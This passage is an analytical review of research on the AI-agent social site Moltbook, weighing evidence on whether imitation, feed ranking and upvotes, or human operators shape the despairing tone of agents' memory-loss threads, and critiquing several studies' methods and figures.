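The change in each distance is its value for the next ten posts minus its value for the current ten. If an agent's distance from its worst posts rises from 0.38 to 0.40 and its distance from its best posts falls from 0.35 to 0.30, net progress is the first change minus the second, or 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. A positive value means that the agent has moved toward what earned votes. Each distance tends to grow because the current ten posts include the best and worst ones and the next ten don't. Subtracting one change from the other largely removes that effect.

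The interaction test, which is the most relevant to imitation, measures whether an agent's posts become more similar to a given post after the agent comments on it. If their average similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.23, for example, the influence score is 0.03. Scores were about as likely to be negative as positive. The vote and interaction tests gave the same result when repeated with short word sequences instead of embeddings. Li, Li and Zhou call this pattern "interaction without influence" and suggest that an agent's path depends on its model or initial prompt.

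These tests are good evidence against large, lasting changes in what agents post about. They say much less about tone within a memory thread, for several reasons:

- They compare an agent's own posts before and after it comments, and leave out the comment itself. A reply that copied the despair around it would not count.
- They average over 20 posts. If only the next post moved closer, by 0.2, the average would rise by just 0.01.
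- Agents with at least one post averaged about 7.5 posts in this period, so only unusually busy agents could have 20 posts on both sides of a comment.
- Agents that commented at all left about 100 comments each on average. The posts after one comment are often also the posts before another, which makes the effect of any single thread hard to isolate.
- The results are distributions without averages or margins of error, so it isn't clear how small an effect the tests could have detected.

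Li, Li and Zhou found continued turnover in agents' vocabulary, with new phrases appearing and old ones disappearing at a steady rate. Dube and colleagues cite this work as support but wrongly say it found the vocabulary converging over time. The two papers agree on the more important point, that agents show little sign of lasting learning from the feed.

### Similar communities without changed agents

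Li, Han and colleagues studied a longer period and found that a community can become more uniform even if its members don't change. They analyzed 42 submolts, excluding "general", in the Observatory Archive from 27 January to 6 May. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 submolts and significantly less alike in eight, including one called "memory". This is slight evidence against the idea that memory posts settle into a formula, although the measure excludes replies.

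A repeat analysis covered only agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. If agents were gradually adopting their submolt's style, these long-standing members should have shown it most clearly. In most of the 31 submolts with enough such agents, they did not become more alike. None of the submolts that became more uniform overall did so significantly among long-standing members.

Newcomers seemed to match their community from the start. An agent's first post in a submolt had an average similarity of 0.47 to that submolt's typical content, compared with 0.34 for another submolt chosen at random. Agents whose posts were closer to the typical content also stayed slightly longer, 3.69 weeks on average compared with 3.40. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that submolts develop their own language mainly by attracting and keeping agents that already fit.

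But a first post doesn't show what an agent was like before it arrived. The agent may have read the submolt's feed just before posting, so the match could be imitation within a single context window. Li, Han and colleagues found that the text of agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts matched, and they take this as a sign of sorting beyond what the profiles describe. We would expect the same result if agents adjusted to the feed as they wrote. Posts in a specialised forum are also similar because they share a subject.

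A few accounts may also create what looks like a habit of the whole population. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, had a language model code 1,706 posts from 19 April to 3 May for strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what agents are owed or threatened by. Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal news and 3.0% of posts that were not about an outside event. But only 26 of 227 authors made any strong claims, and two of them wrote 44% of the total. A single author wrote 46% of the strong claims about legal news, and the effect of legal news was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors.

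Cha and Kim's labels are uncertain, since a second model confirmed only 19 of the 50 strong claims it checked. Still, the concentration of such claims among a few heavy producers is a useful warning for anyone who studies memory threads. If a handful of accounts write most of the despairing replies, there may be no general tendency for imitation or shared files to explain. Researchers should therefore check whether a pattern persists without the busiest accounts before asking what caused it. Cha and Kim note that their data can't show whether the heavy producers are deliberately promoting a view or just have prompts or training that lead to such text.

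### The claim that agents learn from one another

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the same exchanges in terms of learning. For *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, they coded 138 comments, the first 25 to 30 from each of five threads. Two coders agreed well (kappa = 0.78).

| Type of comment | Share |
|---|---|
| Confirms the value of the post | 22% |
| Spam | 19% |
| Extends the idea | 18% |
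| Applies it | 12% |
| Replies in a language other than English | 9% |
| Asks a question | 8% |
| Reflects on thinking or knowledge | 7% |
| Enforces a norm | 5% |

They compare this to peer learning among people, who also often confirm an idea before building on it. They separate three levels: text that resembles learning, changes in behaviour such as saving a note, and real understanding. They claim to show the first, see some evidence of the second in agents that refer to earlier posts, and make no claim about the third. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) takes a similar view of the site, and compares agents' visits to software developers' use of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow alongside their jobs.

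The second level is where the peer-learning account conflicts with that of Dube and colleagues. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have memory files that build up across sessions, while Dube and colleagues say the conditions for learning from the feed are missing. Both are partly right, because an agent can save something from the feed but nothing makes it do so. How often agents save things this way is unclear. One of the comments that Chen and colleagues classed as an application reads "Saving this to my local learnings." If the agent did save the note, it could load the advice in later sessions, and the peer's influence would last. But the sentence is also a common way to praise a post, so the comment alone doesn't show that the agent saved anything.

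XiaoZhuang's thread, where agents recommended ways of keeping notes, would be a good place to look for peer learning. A researcher could count how many of the agents that replied described using these methods before and after the thread, then do the same for agents on similar software that did not reply. OpenClaw's documentation already recommends some of the same habits, so a similar rise in both groups would point to the software, and only a larger rise among the agents that replied would suggest peer learning.

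The subject of a forum also affects how agents write. Chen and colleagues found that 31.3% of posts in "philosophy" contained a question near the start, compared with 7.4% in "general". They suggest that a forum's name and description shift what agents write. In that case, agents would be responding to a shared cue rather than copying each other. But the "philosophy" feed also contains other agents' questions, so the figure is compatible with copying too.

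### Experiments on conformity and conventions

Laboratory experiments show that language models can influence one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that groups of models settled on shared conventions through repeated interaction, with no central coordinator. Li, Li and Zhou cite an earlier study in which groups of chatbots showed human-like conformity and polarisation.

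These findings are compatible with the lack of lasting influence on Moltbook because the conditions differ. In an experiment, an earlier round can affect a later choice only if some record of it is in the context window. Repeated interaction is rare on Moltbook, where few pairs of agents reply to each other. Conventions that take many rounds between the same partners therefore have little chance to form there, but an agent can still conform to text in its context window after reading it once.

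Li, Li and Zhou also ran a small experiment on the site in 2026 to see whether agents shared a sense of who mattered there. They published 45 posts asking for influential users, notable posts or general recommendations. Only 15 received comments, five of those had comments that mentioned a user or post, and one had valid references, which disagreed with one another. This suggests that agents had no common points of reference, though the result may partly reflect how little attention the posts received, since two thirds got no response, compared with about 19% of all posts in their dataset.

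### Where imitation can still work

Agents have the clearest opportunity to imitate each other within one context window, where an agent may see earlier comments along with the post. Dube and colleagues report that substantive comments average 62.6 words, so roughly ten would fit within the 4,000-character limit on a single result. Together they would be several times as long as a typical post, so if they all treat the reset as a death, the agent reads much more text in that tone than the post alone would supply. This can affect the reply even if none of it is saved to a memory file.

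The influence may also last beyond one reply if heartbeats share the agent's main session, as they do under OpenClaw's documented default from April. When that session gets too long, compaction may keep the gist of the thread in its summary.

Imitation can also work through the feed. Suppose one agent reads a post that describes a reset as a funeral and repeats the image in a reply. Its session ends and it keeps no record, but the reply remains on the site. The next day, another agent reads the reply and uses the image in a new post. The image has spread even though neither agent has changed. Dube and colleagues compare this shared stream to "a distributed external memory" to explain how the platform can evolve even though its agents forget.

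It is hard to tell how much of this happens. Li, Li and Zhou found that the average content of each day's posts barely changed after the first few days, so the feed did not shift the whole site toward a new subject. But that average covers tens of thousands of posts a day and could easily hide a change in the small share about memory. Their interaction test would also miss a shift that affected the whole site, since it uses other posts from the same day as its baseline.

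A researcher could look for imitation by tracing distinctive phrases. Ronin's "you don't disappear — you just de-fragment" is a better choice than "Ship of Theseus", which models know from training and can use independently. The researcher would record when the phrase first appeared, then check whether agents that used it later had commented in a thread containing it. Reworded versions are better evidence of imitation than exact copies, which may come from one operator's script. If the phrase mostly turns up among agents that had been in those threads, they probably took it from the feed. If it is just as common among agents with no sign of having been there, or appears in posts older than Ronin's, the more likely source is something the agents share, such as their model or their files.

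## How feed ranking and upvotes affect the tone

The feed's sort order largely determines which posts reach an agent's context window. Votes affect that order, and they could influence the tone of memory threads in three ways. They can put some memory posts in front of more agents than others. The score next to a post may influence how agents reply to it. And an agent whose despairing posts earn upvotes may write more of them.

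Ranking can change the overall tone of replies even if it doesn't change how agents respond to each post. Suppose 50% of replies to a gloomy memory post are distressed, compared with 10% of replies to a calm one. If both posts get the same number of replies, 30% of all replies are distressed. If the feed shows the gloomy post more often and it gets 80% of the replies, the share rises to 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%).

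### The sort orders and the "hot" formula

The README for Moltbook's API code lists four ways to sort posts: "hot", "new", "top" and "rising". It doesn't define them, but on Reddit "new" shows the latest posts first, "top" ranks posts by votes, "rising" shows recent posts that are gaining votes quickly, and "hot" combines votes with age.

In Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, security researchers who studied the site no earlier than mid-February describe the "hot" ranking in Moltbook's public code as Reddit-style. Reddit's own formula is public:

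hot = sign(*v*) · log₁₀(max(|*v*|, 1)) + *t* / 45,000

Here *v* is upvotes minus downvotes, and *t* is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed date in 2005. The logarithm gives the first votes more weight than later ones, according to a comment in the Blender software project's copy of the function. Going from 1 vote to 10 adds one point, as does going from 10 to 100. Posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later also adds one point, so a post with 10 votes ties with a one-vote post that is 12.5 hours newer. A post with a million votes ties with a one-vote post that is 75 hours newer.

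### What an agent sees at each heartbeat

According to Zenity Labs, the heartbeat instructions at the time included three requests for posts:

| Request | Posts returned |
|---|---|
| Newest posts from the agent's submolts and the agents it follows | 15 |
| Newest posts on the whole site | 15 |
| "Hot" posts on the whole site | 10 |

The first two requests returned nearly the same posts, because every new agent subscribes to "general" by default and most posts appeared there. An agent that made all three requests would therefore see about 25 different posts, ten of them from the "hot" list. It might see fewer, because OpenClaw cuts off each result at 4,000 characters. Posts in Feng and colleagues' data average about 464 characters, so fewer than ten would fit.

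When Zenity Labs looked, token spam was flooding "general", and an ordinary post dropped out of the 15 newest results in less than a minute. An agent that checks every 30 minutes would have about a 3% chance of seeing it. Elsewhere the researchers say that a post stayed visible in the "new" feed for five to ten minutes, which would raise the chance to between 17% and 33%. Either way, the chance depends on when the agent posts and how much others are posting, so the "new" order can favour agents that post often but not despairing posts over calm ones.

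Feed ranking also had less influence on which posts got comments in the first week, because most posts got at least one. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compares the weeks before and after 5 February, when Moltbook shortened the recommended interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because the number of posts grew much faster than the number of comments. Much of that growth was token spam, so the share for memory posts may have fallen less. Even so, almost any memory post from the first week was likely to get a comment, while later ones had to compete for attention.

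### Posts that stayed "hot" for weeks

Zenity Labs found that some posts had held leading positions in the "hot" list for more than 17 days. Under Reddit's formula and constant, a 17-day-old post is 32.6 points behind a new one, so it would need about 10³² times as many votes to rank equally. The researchers conclude that the live site either runs different code or doesn't work as intended. They also estimate that a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to enter the top ten, which suggests that the list orders posts mostly by total votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues' dataset includes a "hot" score for each post, so a researcher could probably recover the real formula by comparing the scores with the posts' votes and ages.

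An agent that checks the feed every 30 minutes for 17 days would see the same post 816 times. This is an upper limit, because the suggested interval in Moltbook's heartbeat file was "every few hours". At four-hour intervals, the agent would see the post 102 times. That is still far more exposure than usual, since most agents would never see an ordinary post in the "new" results.

Zenity Labs attributes the stuck posts' 43,000 to 113,000 comments and relatively few upvotes to these repeat visits. An agent can add a new comment to the same post on every visit, but a second upvote cancels its first. An agent that commented and upvoted at all 816 checks would leave 816 comments and no upvote. At that rate, about 140 agents could produce 113,000 comments.

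Bots that flood threads could produce the same totals, and they probably account for many of the comments. Heartbeat comments from one agent should arrive at least half an hour apart, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 26.1% of the gaps between consecutive actions were shorter than a second among the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their data. Repeat visits also matter little for ordinary posts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed about 740,000 posts for 72 hours, leaving out flooded ones, and found that on average 98.3% of the comments arrived within the first day.

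It is unclear whether any of the stuck posts were about memory. If one was, its thread would probably make the agents look more formulaic than they are. An agent that kept no note of its earlier comment can reply again as if for the first time, so a hundred agents could leave thousands of similar consolations. Counting each agent once per thread removes most of this effect.

### How unequal the votes are

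In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied 20,040 posts from the first 12 days and found that the top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of the upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all accounts have the same amount and approaches 1 if one account has everything, was 0.992 for upvotes received and 0.601 for the number of posts per account. Without those top accounts, the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.786.

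Exact upvote counts are unreliable because two studies report conflicting numbers. Price and colleagues report one post with 886,840 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who cover 1.3 million posts over 40 days, found a maximum of 7,858 upvotes on a post and a total of about 3.2 million. The post from Price and colleagues' smaller dataset would make up 28% of that total. Moltbook may have removed inflated votes between the two crawls, but neither group explains the difference. Zerhoudi and colleagues still found that the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of upvotes.

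Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the time of their first post, and the average number of upvotes fell from 1,692 in the earliest group to 33, 16 and 1.9 in the later ones. The early accounts had more time to collect votes, so the gap overstates their advantage. Even so, a list of the most upvoted memory posts will mostly contain posts from the first days, and their tone may not represent what agents wrote later.

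Votes on replies are much rarer. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, so on average only about three replies in a thread of 100 would have any. Votes are therefore a poor record of which replies agents prefer. But the API can sort comments by "top", and in that order a single vote would lift a reply above almost all the others and could determine which one later agents read first.

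### Upvotes grow more slowly than discussions

On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found a weaker relation on Moltbook:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

Ten times as many comments therefore go with only 6.2 times as many upvotes, and a hundred times as many comments with 38 times as many upvotes. The number of direct replies grows almost in proportion to the number of comments, with an exponent of 1.03, as it does among humans. The researchers tested four explanations for the upvote exponent and rejected all of them:

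| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Large discussions attract more downvotes | Downvotes are 0.31% of votes, and upvotes minus downvotes have the same exponent |
| Votes follow the author's standing | The exponent stays between 0.67 and 0.91 among authors with similar karma or followings |
| Comments keep arriving after votes stop | The exponent is about 0.67 when all posts are compared at the same age |
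| Arguments attract replies but not votes | The exponent is lower for agreeable discussions (0.754) than for contentious ones (0.788) |

Zerhoudi and colleagues offer another reason votes lag behind comments. Commenting was on Moltbook's heartbeat checklist for agents, but upvoting was only general advice until about 1 March, when it was added to the checklist. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since in the four days after the change the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. A general reluctance to vote also can't explain the exponent, because it would reduce upvotes on small and large discussions alike and leave the exponent at 1.

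Cancelled votes might explain it, and the four tests don't cover them. If agents that return to a post add comments but cancel their own votes, upvotes should grow in proportion to the number of different commenters, not the number of comments. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's data could be used to check this.

The exponent also limits how much ranking can favour distress. Negative posts attract about 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. If the usual relation between comments and upvotes holds for them, they would have about 2.8 times as many upvotes. Reddit's formula would then rank them in the "hot" list as if they had been posted about five and a half hours later. That advantage would be modest, but it could be much larger on a list that keeps posts for weeks.

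### Whether visible scores change the replies

Moltbook's API returns vote and comment counts with each post, so an agent may read the score along with the text. In a 2013 experiment on humans that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. No comparable experiment on Moltbook has tested whether a high score makes agents more likely to agree with a despairing post.

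The available correlations are hard to interpret. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's upvotes are moderately correlated with its number of comments (*r* = 0.317) but hardly at all with its length (*r* = 0.063). They suggest a loop in which early votes raise a post in the feed, which brings comments and then more votes. But agents could also vote and comment on the same posts because they like the same things, even if they never see the score.

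Better evidence that agents respond to what they see comes from outside Moltbook. In June 2026, thousands of agents used a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses a complete record of what the agents wrote and what each could see before writing. Three simple models of copying, with one adjustable number each, reproduced how many agents met on a page, how often parts of their names recurred, and how pages were consistent internally but different from one another. The study examined displayed text rather than scores, and a model that reproduces the overall pattern doesn't prove that each agent copied. Still, the results make it plausible that the memory replies shown first could influence the next ones.

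### Whether rewards change what agents write next

Feng and colleagues argue that upvotes change agents' behaviour. In the MoltNet data, they measured what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one, and how similar its posts were to its profile description before and after that point.

The share of an agent's posts that came after its best-scoring one was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that rewards make agents post more. But agents with more karma may have written more posts, which would raise the share even if rewards had no effect. If an agent with *n* posts is equally likely to get its best score on any of them, the average share that comes later is (*n* − 1) / 2*n*, or 33% for agents with three posts and 45% for agents with ten. This average is always below 50%,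 so chance alone can't produce 60%. The advantage of early posts could, because an agent whose best-scoring post came early has more posts after it.

The similarity test covered 9,214 agents. After their most upvoted post, 71.0% wrote posts less like their profile descriptions, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The test had no control group, and similarity falls over time anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average dropped from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. An agent that introduces itself in its first post and then writes about other things would show the same drift without any votes. Some of the drop could also come from agents that later took up token minting, if the test included minting commands.

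Even if agents really do drift away from the profile, that doesn't mean they are moving toward what earns votes. Li, Li and Zhou tested for movement toward what earns votes and found none beyond chance, so their test is the better evidence on whether votes teach agents to write despairing posts. Their result doesn't contradict the drift result, because the two measure different things.

Agents in these studies may also have rarely seen their scores. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the heartbeat checklist had no step for checking reactions to an agent's own posts until about 1 March, and that 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads. The new checklist put replying to activity on the agent's own posts first. Both studies use data from before that change, so Li, Li and Zhou's test would be worth repeating on posts from March onward.

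### Do upvotes favour existential angst?

In Astral Codex Ten's selection from the site's first days, the most upvoted post described a routine coding task, and the second was XiaoZhuang's request for help with context compression. Neither is a lament about death, so these rankings don't support the popular explanation that the site has gloomier posts because upvotes reward existential angst. Two posts are weak evidence, though, especially given the doubts about early vote counts.

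Wieczorek's sample offers a better test, though it is limited to science-related posts. Posts on identity and consciousness received 1.97 times as many comments as other posts, and technical posts on how agents are built received 1.84 times as many. After he controlled for the number of comments, identity posts had no clear advantage in upvotes. Only posts on philosophical questions such as ethics had one, with 1.58 times as many upvotes. Each additional comment went with 1.75% more upvotes, so about 40 extra comments went with twice as many.

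On this evidence, existential posts attract conversation but earn few more votes than other busy threads. Technical posts about memory files may do almost as well. Nobody has directly compared the votes that distressed, calm and practical memory posts receive. Such a comparison should match posts by length and author karma, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that both strongly predict whether a post gets any response.

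### A comparison that would isolate ranking

No published test isolates the effect of ranking in memory threads. A partial test is possible with public data, because the volume of other posts determines how quickly a memory post drops out of the "new" results. A researcher could compare the replies to distressed and calm memory posts during busy minutes and quiet ones. The number of other posts doesn't depend on the tone of a particular memory post, so a difference in replies between busy and quiet minutes would point to exposure. Replies might still differ because different agents are active at different times, so the comparison should stay within the same hours of the day.

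A full test would randomise the order in which agents see posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) instructs its agents to request the 25 newest posts and comment on three, so a researcher can set the sort order by editing one line. The simulated feed in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) scores posts with a version of Reddit's formula, then adds random noise separately for each agent so that they don't all crowd around the same post. It also removes posts each agent has already commented on, which would prevent the repeat visits that Zenity Labs describes.

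To test how ranking and scores affect the tone of memory threads, a researcher could give every agent the same set of distressed, calm and practical posts. Half of the agents would see them in "hot" order and half in random order, and some agents in each half would also see the scores. If the order changes which posts get replies but not the tone of replies to any given post, ranking affects tone only by changing which posts agents see. If agents that see a high score answer the same post with more distress than agents that don't, the score itself has an effect. The test would need to run for several rounds, with new votes changing the "hot" order, because a small early advantage may take time to grow.

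## How far human operators set the tone

Feed ranking affects which memory posts other agents see, but not the content of those posts. An agent's operator can influence the content in ways that range from adding a line to a character file to typing the whole post. If people dictated the most despairing posts, the tone of those posts would be better evidence of what people find striking than of how agents write.

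### Four forms of seeding

| Form, weakest first | What the operator does | Who chooses the words | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file | Describes a character or interests in a file such as SOUL.md | The model | The same interests and manner in most of the agent's posts |
| Suggested topic | Tells the agent what to write about, once or as a standing order | The model | A run of posts on one subject, or one post far from the usual subjects |
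| Dictated text | Gives the agent a finished text to publish | The operator | Wording unlike the agent's other posts, or the same text on another site |
| Posting as the agent | Sends a text to Moltbook with the agent's API key | The operator | The same as for dictated text |

Public data can't separate the last two forms, because Moltbook receives the same kind of request either way. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* that the site doesn't record whether people draft or edit their agents' posts.

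An operator can set a tone without meaning to. The default identity files describe forgetting, and an operator who never opens them leaves that description in place. The job an operator gives an agent can also set the tone unintentionally. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the agent that gave an Islamic perspective on a change of model did so because its operator uses it for prayer reminders.

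It can be hard to tell when an operator has suggested a topic. One operator whom Lai and colleagues interviewed, User J, uses his agent to create demand for a service that helps agents turn plans into physical action, apparently by letting them hire people. The agent posts lines such as "reasoning is cheap; effect is expensive" and waits for other agents to complain about their limits, without openly advertising the service. A researcher classifying posts could easily mistake such a line for distress about being an agent.

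An operator can even supply the memory an agent describes. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent named Emma that told a story from the previous year, although the first version of OpenClaw was not released until the end of December. When other agents doubted the story, Emma pointed to a Reddit comment in which its operator had told it eight months earlier, about an assistant with the same name. The agent may have got the story from an older set of files, or the operator may have suggested the post.

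Alexander also suspects some "direct human puppeteering" of eudaemon_0, which campaigned for an encrypted messaging app that its operator had built. In its reply about memory files, the same agent said that the risk of its human forgetting "keeps me up". Nothing shows that a person wrote that reply, but the agent's other posts served its operator's interests, so its replies are poor evidence of what agents write unprompted.

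### Open accounts and staged screenshots

In Moltbook's first days, an exposed database let anyone post as any agent, not just their own, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026). The security company Wiz found 1.5 million API tokens in the database, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Moltbook reset the tokens when it restarted on 3 February, so doubt about who wrote a post applies mainly to earlier posts. Neither *The Moltbook Illusion* nor the Platformer article mentions an outsider writing a post about memory.

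Platformer reports that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its operator's credit card details. Several others, about agents wanting to talk in private, appeared to promote commercial services. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" while quoting screenshots that turned out to be fake. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

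None of the staged posts Platformer describes is about memory loss. Researchers can check a screenshot of a memory post by searching the public collections for its text. If the post is missing, someone may have invented it, or Moltbook may have deleted it. The Observatory Archive is the best place to look for deleted posts because it took daily snapshots. Lai and colleagues merged it with their own two crawls and found 282,644 posts and comments that were only in the archive.

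### A test based on timing

Li tried to identify human influence from the times at which agents post. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so at irregular moments. He measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Suppose one agent's gaps are 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours, and another's are 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 14 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the first agent's CoV is about 0.2 and the second's is about 1.4. Li treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence.

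His revised paper covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the site's first fourteen days. He could classify only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.

| CoV | Agents | Share | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1 to 2 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

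By this test, 54.8% of the classified agents showed human influence and 15.3% were autonomous. The human-influenced group is 9.6% of all agents in the data, because 82% posted too rarely to classify. The result also depends on the rules. In the first version of the paper, five days earlier, Li required only three posts and had fewer days of data, and the human-influenced share was 36.8%.

### Problems with the timing test

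An agent can wake on a perfectly regular schedule and still not look autonomous from the timing of its posts. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts on each visit with probability *p*. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*), or 0.71 if it posts on half of its visits. The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its visits. Few agents are likely to do that, since Moltbook's instructions ranked writing new posts last.

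Random skipping never pushes the CoV above 1, but an interruption can. An agent that posted every four hours, ten times before Moltbook's shutdown and ten times after it, would have eighteen four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap. Its CoV would be about 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown.

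Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. It shows that software triggered the posts but not who wrote them, and an operator could put a finished text on a timer. Rosa's nearly identical posts about dying, which appeared every few hours, fit that explanation as well as they fit a model repeating itself. The test also can't detect persona files or standing instructions about topics, which influence what an agent posts without changing its schedule.

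Lai and colleagues used a different test and reached almost the opposite result. They compared the logarithms of the gaps between an agent's posts or comments with the agent's median. If they used natural logarithms, an agent passed when at least half of its gaps were within a factor of about 2.7 of its median gap. They tested 38,199 agents that were old enough, had written at least ten texts and had no more than one silence of over a week. Of these, 30,076 (79%) passed. The agent with the 14-hour gap would pass if it kept up the same pattern, and so would the one that ran through the shutdown.

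Neither team had posts whose true authorship it knew. In his first version, Li supported the timing test with two other signs of human influence, finding that agents with irregular timing had more promotional posts and more often had owners with no followers on X. In the revision, he found no significant link between timing and either sign. He concludes that timing and these signs measure different things, and he bases his argument mainly on the shutdown.

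### The 44-hour shutdown

When Moltbook came back online, every operator had to reconnect their agent. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some agents differently from others. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He takes this to mean that human-operated agents returned first, and that the timing test therefore does detect human operation.

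Two problems weaken the comparison. The 36.9% figure matches the first version's classification, and Li kept it in the revision although the overall share had risen to 54.8%. Agents that posted both before and after the shutdown can also look less regular than new agents because their records contain a long gap.

Even a sound comparison would show only that these agents had attentive operators. Someone who reconnects an agent within six hours may then leave it running without directing what it writes. Li also says at one point that autonomous agents had to wait for their operators to notice the outage, but at another that they needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the operators did. He uses the second account to explain why 47.9% of active agents looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February.

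The dates don't agree either. The methods section has the shutdown running from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. The introduction gives the start date as 1 February, and a start at the same hour that day would make it 44. But Li also counts 101 comments by four busy accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is right.

### Where the viral themes began

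Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each theme, he searched for keywords, found the earliest post that contained one, and checked the timing of its author's posts. He then compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Share before | Share after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | Human-seeded |
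| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Not given | 2.5 times lower | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 0.43% | 0.06% | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% | Mixed |

None of the six themes began with an agent that the test classed as autonomous. The abstract says that four came from accounts with irregular timing, but only three did. Li counted hostility to humans as the fourth because it declined sharply after the restart.

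A decline in posts on a theme is weak evidence that humans seeded it. Posts about "my human" fell almost fourfold, more than posts about consciousness, yet Li attributes the "my human" theme to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". Promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% over the same period, which would reduce the share of most other themes.

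The earliest keyword match is also weak evidence of where a theme came from. The first consciousness post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks it reads like careful human writing, but a language model could easily produce such a post. Agents that load the same character file can also arrive at the subject separately, in which case no single author started it. Astral Codex Ten gives a conflicting account of Crustafarianism, reporting that the operator behind the religion's submolt said his agent had founded it "while I slept".

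Memory loss is not one of the six themes. The consciousness keywords include "awareness" and "existence", but a post about waking up without notes might not contain any of the keywords. To trace memory loss in the same way, a researcher should record the first twenty or so memory posts and their owners, not just the earliest, because one irregular author is weak evidence about the rest.

### Four accounts with a third of the comments

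The clearest evidence of human direction comes from the comments. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32% of the comments in Li's first dataset (131,399 of 405,707). They posted almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script.

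However, the revision weakens the claim of a single operator. Each account's comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. Li now suggests either several operators or one script with many different prompts. The 32% is a share of only the comments he collected. He puts the total posted on the site by 10 February at 3.86 million, of which the four accounts' collected comments would be only 3.4%.

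These accounts could affect the apparent tone of memory threads in two ways. They usually commented within about 12 minutes of a post, so agents that arrived later may have read their comments first. Their comments can also outweigh other replies in a count, unless the researcher counts each agent only once per thread. This isn't possible for the 174,282 comments (39% of the revised dataset) that have no author name, so a researcher should code those separately.

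### How far an operator's influence reaches

The first version of the paper is the source of a widely repeatable figure, a half-life of 0.65 reply levels for human influence. With a half-life of *h*, the share left after *d* levels is:

share left = 0.5^(*d*/*h*)

A half-life of 0.65 levels leaves about 34% after one level (0.5^(1/0.65)) and about 12% after two. The 95% confidence interval for the half-life, 0.52 to 0.78, gives a range of 26% to 41% after one level. In the revision, Li replaced the single figure with two: 0.58 levels for threads started by human-influenced agents and 0.72 for threads started by autonomous agents. These leave 30% and 38% after one level, and 9% and 15% after two.

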